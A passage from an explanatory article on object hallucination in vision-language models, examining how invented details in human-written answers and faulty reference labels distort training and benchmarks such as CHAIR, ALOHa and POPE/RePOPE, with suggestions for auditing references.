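|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
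| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The models usually recognized what was there and rarely said that a statue was present. They made more errors with the cap, and still more when the question assumed the cap was there. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from the wording of the request and from learned associations between objects, and less from failures to recognize what is in the image.

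That conclusion holds for whole objects, but the test didn't cover the small print and other fine details that KnowAda removes. The training data could still be a cause, because a model has to learn somewhere that caps go with bats. It can learn this from accurate answers too, since most baseball players do wear caps. But accurate answers about players without caps also teach the model to check the photo, and that lesson is lost when an answer invents a cap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the models' expectations came from accurate answers, from invented details or from text they were trained on before any images.

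Training may also explain part of the failure on leading questions, since a model can learn to accept what a question assumes from records that a language model wrote from captions alone. Khayatan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they showed that training on preference data that favoured answers based on the image could reduce the problem.

Molmo, which was trained partly on descriptions that people spoke aloud, did better than LLaVA-1.5 but worse than Qwen2.5-VL on the leading questions. These models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether the spoken descriptions helped.

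### Learning from the model's own answers

Text that the model being trained didn't write may also be at a disadvantage in preference training, even when it is accurate. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write five answers to each prompt. A classifier then picked one without hallucinations as the preferred answer and one with hallucinations as the rejected answer. In a second version, they kept the rejected answers but replaced the preferred ones with reference answers from the original datasets.

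The model had already been through one round of training. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Second round of training | Hallucination score, Object HalBench | Answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.67 | 50% |
| Reference answers preferred | 24.33 | 48% |
| Model's own answers preferred | 13.67 | 34% |
| Model's own answers preferred, without filtering | 19.00 | 65% |

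The model improved more when it learned from its own accurate answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues explain that preference training mostly shifts probability among answers the model might already write. If the model would almost never write the reference answer, training it to prefer that answer has little effect, and a wrong answer can remain the most probable one. This explanation also fits RLHF-V, an earlier project in which people corrected a model's own answers.

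The researchers assume that the reference answers contain no hallucinations. If some do, those hallucinations could explain part of the difference, and this experiment can't separate their effect from that of unfamiliar wording.

The last row of the table is more relevant to invented details. Normally the researchers dropped a prompt if all five answers contained a hallucination or if none did. Without this filter, some of the preferred answers contained hallucinations, and the model made more errors on MMHal-Bench than before the second round. This suggests that rewarding answers with invented details does harm. But removing the filter also added pairs in which both answers were accurate, so the hallucinations in preferred answers may not be the only cause. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, but a rise from 34% to 65% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

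### Has anyone isolated human inventions?

None of these experiments isolates details that people invented by accident. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it directly varies the share of wrong answers. The researchers took 100,000 examples from a later LLaVA mixture and had GPT-4o replace some correct answers with incorrect ones.

But GPT-4o's errors may not resemble human ones. A person who invents a cash box usually gets the rest of the scene right and chooses something that belongs at a bread stall. By the loss argument, such errors should be worse than random ones because they form a pattern the model can learn. If GPT-4o's errors don't follow a pattern, the paper's results could understate the harm of human inventions. The paper also scored its models on 11 general test sets, which measures invention less directly than counting the invented details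 in the models' descriptions.

A better experiment would start with human-written answers in which reviewers had marked the invented details. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original answers, a second on the same answers without the inventions, and a third on the same answers with an equal amount of true detail removed. The third copy would show how much of any improvement came from shorter answers. People would then check the models' descriptions of new photos, including some that lack an object most people would expect.

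## How do errors in human answers distort tests for hallucination?

Checking a model's descriptions against photos takes people a long time, so many tests compare the descriptions with a reference answer, a human-written caption or answer treated as correct. If the reference contains an invented detail, the test can fail to penalize a model that repeats it and wrongly penalize one that omits or denies it.

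Suppose a test uses the constructed bread-stall answer as its reference, with the cash box left in. A toy score adds one point for each claim that agrees with the reference and subtracts one for each claim that conflicts with it. Other claims don't affect the score. The table counts only claims about the woman, the bread and the spot beside her.

| Model's answer | Score against the reference | Score against the photo |
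|---|---|---|
| A woman is behind some bread, with a cash box beside her | 3 | 1 |
| A woman is behind some bread | 2 | 2 |
| A woman is behind some bread, and the ground beside her is empty | 1 | 3 |

The faulty reference reverses the ranking, putting the answer with the invented box first and the one that correctly reports an empty spot last. The middle answer contains no mistake, but it still ranks below the one with the invented box because it misses a point.

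The guesses in the reference cause a similar problem. A model that calls the woman a baker would gain a point, although the photo doesn't show what she does for a living. A model that learned from the same kind of captions is more likely to make that guess, so it may score higher because it shares the writers' habits.

### How an invented object enters CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a common measure of how often captions mention absent objects. It has two versions, and lower scores are better:

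CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIR covers only the 80 object types that COCO's annotators labelled. A program matches each word in a caption against a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It then checks whether each matched object is in the photo's truth set, the list of objects treated as present.

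The truth set combines COCO's object labels with the objects named in the photo's human captions. An object therefore counts as present if even one caption writer names it.

Rohrbach and colleagues had a good reason to include captions, because COCO labels dining tables but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "tables". Without the captions, CHAIR would penalize a model for correctly mentioning a coffee table. Captions alone wouldn't be enough, because people leave out many objects. The researchers report that using only labels or only captions gave higher, less accurate hallucination rates. But adding any object to the truth set, real or invented, can only lower the rate, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the captions were right.

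The cash box can't affect CHAIR because it isn't one of the 80 types, but a chair can. Suppose one of five caption writers mentions a chair at the bread stall when there isn't one. A model then writes, "A woman is behind a table of bread, next to a chair." CHAIR finds three objects: a person, a table and a chair.

| Truth set | Hallucinated object | CHAIRi | Does the caption count towards CHAIRs? |
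|---|---|---|---|
| Person, table | Chair | 1/3 | Yes |
| Person, table, chair | None | 0 | No |

A caption that mentions only the woman and the table scores 0 with either truth set, so the writer's mistake hides the difference between the two models. CHAIR doesn't penalize leaving out the chair, but some researchers also report recall, which *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes as a check on how many truth-set objects the captions mention. With the invented chair in the truth set, the false caption would have a recall of 3/3 and the accurate one 2/3.

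CHAIR may also mishandle denials. The procedure Rohrbach and colleagues describe has no step for negation, so "there is no chair" would count as mentioning a chair. Even with a correct truth set, CHAIR would then count a true statement as a hallucination.

One writer is enough to add an object, so having several captions per photo increases the risk of including an invented one, as it does when a reward model relies on captions. Requiring three of the five writers to agree would remove most one-off mistakes, but also real objects that only one or two people mentioned.

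Researchers still use CHAIR, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. But papers describe its truth set differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions only the captions, and *Exploring Causes* mentions only the object labels. If researchers also build the truth set in different ways, a chair invented in a human caption could make a model's false mention of a chair count as correct in one project and as a hallucination in another, though both would report the result as CHAIR.

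### More objects, more room for inventions

A test that covers more objects also accepts more invented ones. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces CHAIR's fixed list with a truth set, which combines any visible objects a language model extracts from the human captions with objects a separate program detects in the image. Each object in a model's caption is scored by its similarity to an object in this set, so if the reference mentions a dog, "wolf" loses fewer points than "potato". The cash box could enter the truth set, and a model that repeated it would get full marks.

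ALOHa treats hedges differently in model captions and human captions. If a model writes that there may be a Frisbee, ALOHa doesn't score the Frisbee. If a human writes the same thing, ALOHa adds the Frisbee to its truth set. Petryk and colleagues chose this rule so that the set would cover as much as possible. But if a human writes "there may be a cash box" when there isn't one, ALOHa could miss the hallucination in a model's caption that states the cash box as fact.

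On a test set labelled by experts, ALOHa identified a hallucinated object in 20.3% of the captions that contained one, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Without the objects found by its detector, ALOHa's figure was 19.6%, so its performance depends mostly on the human captions. The detector wouldn't protect against objects invented in those captions, because it can only add objects to the truth set, not remove them.

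### What happened when researchers corrected POPE

POPE, another common test, has six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", for each of 500 COCO photos. Three are about objects supposedly present in the photo and three about objects supposedly absent. The answers come from COCO's object labels, not from captions or other written answers, so POPE can illustrate how faulty references affect a test but not how often writers invent details.

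Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people label the objects again and agree on each answer.

| Original answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involved a similar or related object. For example, annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels involved things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear".

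Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and compared the scores of 17 models. POPE's main score, F1, penalizes both false "yes" answers and missed objects. The table shows five of the models. Their scores are averages over POPE's three versions, which differ only in the method for choosing the absent objects.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 and rank on POPE | F1 and rank on RePOPE |
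|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The changes in rank look dramatic partly because only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth in the original scores. But they also follow a pattern in this table, where the models that gave the most "yes" answers fell and those that gave fewer rose.

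The original labels had counted correct denials as errors. InternVL2.5-78B seemed to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects that POPE listed as present, but with the new labels it missed an average of 78. Most of its supposed misses were objects that weren't there or whose presence was debatable.

The original labels also led to some wrong "yes" answers being counted as correct, because they listed absent objects as present. After the correction, in the version that picks absent objects at random, InternVL2.5-78B's false "yes" answers rose from 12 to 33, and InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 60 to 111.

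Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Even a perfect model would be marked wrong on at least 9.3% of POPE's "yes" questions. *SpecLook* (November 2026) presents a method that answers some visual questions early, from a single view of the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these early answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of them are right and 41 are excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors, about a quarter of the original number.

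### Are human descriptions a reliable basis for tests?

Before RePOPE, van Miltenburg (2020) argued in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* that crowd workers' captions are not a reliable basis for evaluation, because workers often speculate even when the instructions forbid it. He was referring to tests that score a model's caption by its similarity to human ones. For image 8063007, four of the five human captions mention a workplace relationship, so a caption about a boss criticizing an employee would share more words with most of them than "two people are standing indoors" would.

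Van Miltenburg also objected that captions of the same photo vary too much to show what a good one looks like, partly because nobody told the writers what the captions were for. Workers who wrote German captions even discussed the task's purpose on online forums. He identified a risk but didn't measure how much speculation changes models' scores. *CCCaption*, a 2026 captioning method, starts from a similar complaint that human references are often incomplete or even incorrect.

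He thought that better human references could still be useful. He proposed more detailed guidelines, based on the needs of visually impaired users and a study of what people actually write. He also suggested a program that could check descriptions against the guidelines as people write. Such a program could flag a word like "boss", but it would have to examine the photo to catch an invented chair.

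One solution is to use several references, so that no single writer's guess determines the score. *DENEB* (2024) compares a caption with several references and with the image itself. Its developers tested it on FOIL, among other datasets, and describe it as robust against hallucinations. But FOIL puts wrong objects into the captions being scored, so it doesn't test how well a metric handles wrong objects in the references.

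Using several reference answers reduces the problem only if the test compares them with one another. CHAIR accepts anything that any writer mentions, so extra captions make it more lenient. Voting or averaging can reduce the influence of a chair that one writer invented, but not of a boss that most of the writers imagined.

Another approach is to check claims directly against the image. Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of 10,216 sentences from 1,400 descriptions by 14 models, along with explanations of the errors. People had earlier compared captions with photos for THumB, but those captions were short. Programs can do such checks more cheaply. FaithScore, as described in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), splits a text into simple statements and uses a vision-language model to check whether each is correct.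 *VCap* (2026) keeps the reference caption but instructs the judge to rely on the image if the two conflict.

If a test uses no reference captions, a caption writer's error can't make an invented detail count as correct, but the result then depends on the model doing the checking. If that model also assumes the woman is a baker, it will accept the guess. Petryk and colleagues argue for keeping references because they show which details people consider important, which a program can only approximate. That is a good reason to use human descriptions to decide what an answer should cover, but not to decide whether a claim is true.

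Accurate references wouldn't fix every problem with these tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, compared CHAIRi with the number of hallucinations that people found in four models' answers, using 50 images per model. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.04, so CHAIRi was almost useless for predicting the human counts. They attribute this to CHAIR's design, which divides by the number of objects mentioned, making errors in wordy answers less visible, and ignores wrong attributes and relations.

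### Human descriptions as truth in 2026

Long human-written descriptions now serve as references too. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, from October 2026, uses descriptions from DOCCI and ImageInWords. One language model splits each description into claims, and another labels each claim as supported, contradicted or omitted by a model's caption. The researchers also trained a model with a reward much like the toy score. The reward adds points for supported claims, subtracts points for contradicted ones and ignores omitted ones.

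Two volunteers checked samples of these verdicts against the images. Of 150 claims marked as supported, they confirmed 142 and found 8 unconfirmed or ambiguous. Of 150 sentences marked as contradicted, 139 did conflict with the image, 8 were unclear, and in the other 3 the reference was wrong. Correcting those three changed the main result, the rise in contradicted content towards the middle of a caption, only from 0.101 to 0.099.

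This is reassuring, but the audit has gaps. The volunteers came from the researchers' own circle, and all the supported claims came from one model's captions. The volunteers also didn't check omitted claims, so the audit would miss a case where a reference invents a cash box and a model rightly leaves it out.

The researchers also scored the human descriptions and counted at most 0.2% of the content as contradicted. But they compared each description with claims taken from that same description, so an invented cash box would have counted as supported. They say this is a consistency check, not an independent test.

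Other projects use human text as at least part of the ground truth. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) includes instructions for finding hallucinations in a description by comparing it with Visual Genome's annotations of image regions, and then rewriting the description. If an annotation is wrong, the rewrite could add an error. Visual Genome's annotators also didn't label every object, so true details can look invented. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* does not test its models on Visual Genome for this reason. For ZINA's corrections, Wada and colleagues average a text's similarity to the image and to a reference, which reduces but doesn't remove the reference's influence. Yanuka and colleagues measured how many details from human captions KnowAda's models covered, so omitting an invented detail could have lowered a model's score.

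RefCOCO and its two variants test whether a model can find the object that a short human-written phrase describes, so an audit of them comes closer to written answers than RePOPE does. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* reports labelling errors in 14% of RefCOCO, 24% of RefCOCO+ and 5% of RefCOCOg. Several models' accuracy improved significantly when the researchers excluded the faulty items. These figures cover labelling errors in general, so they don't measure how many phrases contained an invented detail.

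### What testers can do

Testers can audit their references before using them to score models. They could take a random sample of claims from the references and have people compare each one with the photo, whether or not any model mentioned it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which re-annotates COCO's 2017 validation images, warns that people who are unsure tend to accept a label they are offered. For the bread stall, "What is beside her?" should therefore be a better audit question than "Is that a cash box?" The study corrected for this bias and collected 11 more responses for ambiguous cases.

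Testers can also count unsupported claims separately from contradicted ones, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* does for objects. Readers could then decide how serious a guess like "baker" is.

A claim that the reference doesn't mention may still be true, so it needs its own category. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, volunteers examined sentences that matched nothing in the reference, all from the last quarter of captions. Most were filler, 8% to 14% (depending on the model) were correct details missing from the reference, and 4% to 5% were wrong. Counting all of these sentences as hallucinations would have been a much bigger mistake than ignoring them.

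Finally, testers can publish their corrections, as Neuhaus and Hein did, although other researchers may not adopt them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original validation labels in ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, are wrong. Most researchers still use those labels, which date from 2012. Volkov and colleagues argue that one round of correction can't be enough at this scale, because annotators discover some errors and unclear definitions only as they work.

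Their new labels raised accuracy by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models but by at most 1.2% for models trained conventionally on labelled images. The conventional models may have learned the old labels' mistakes, which would have raised their scores on the old test. But the new labels also differ in other ways, such as allowing several objects per image. Reporting results with both the old and the corrected labels, as *SpecLook* does for POPE, lets readers see whether a model's lead depends on the errors.
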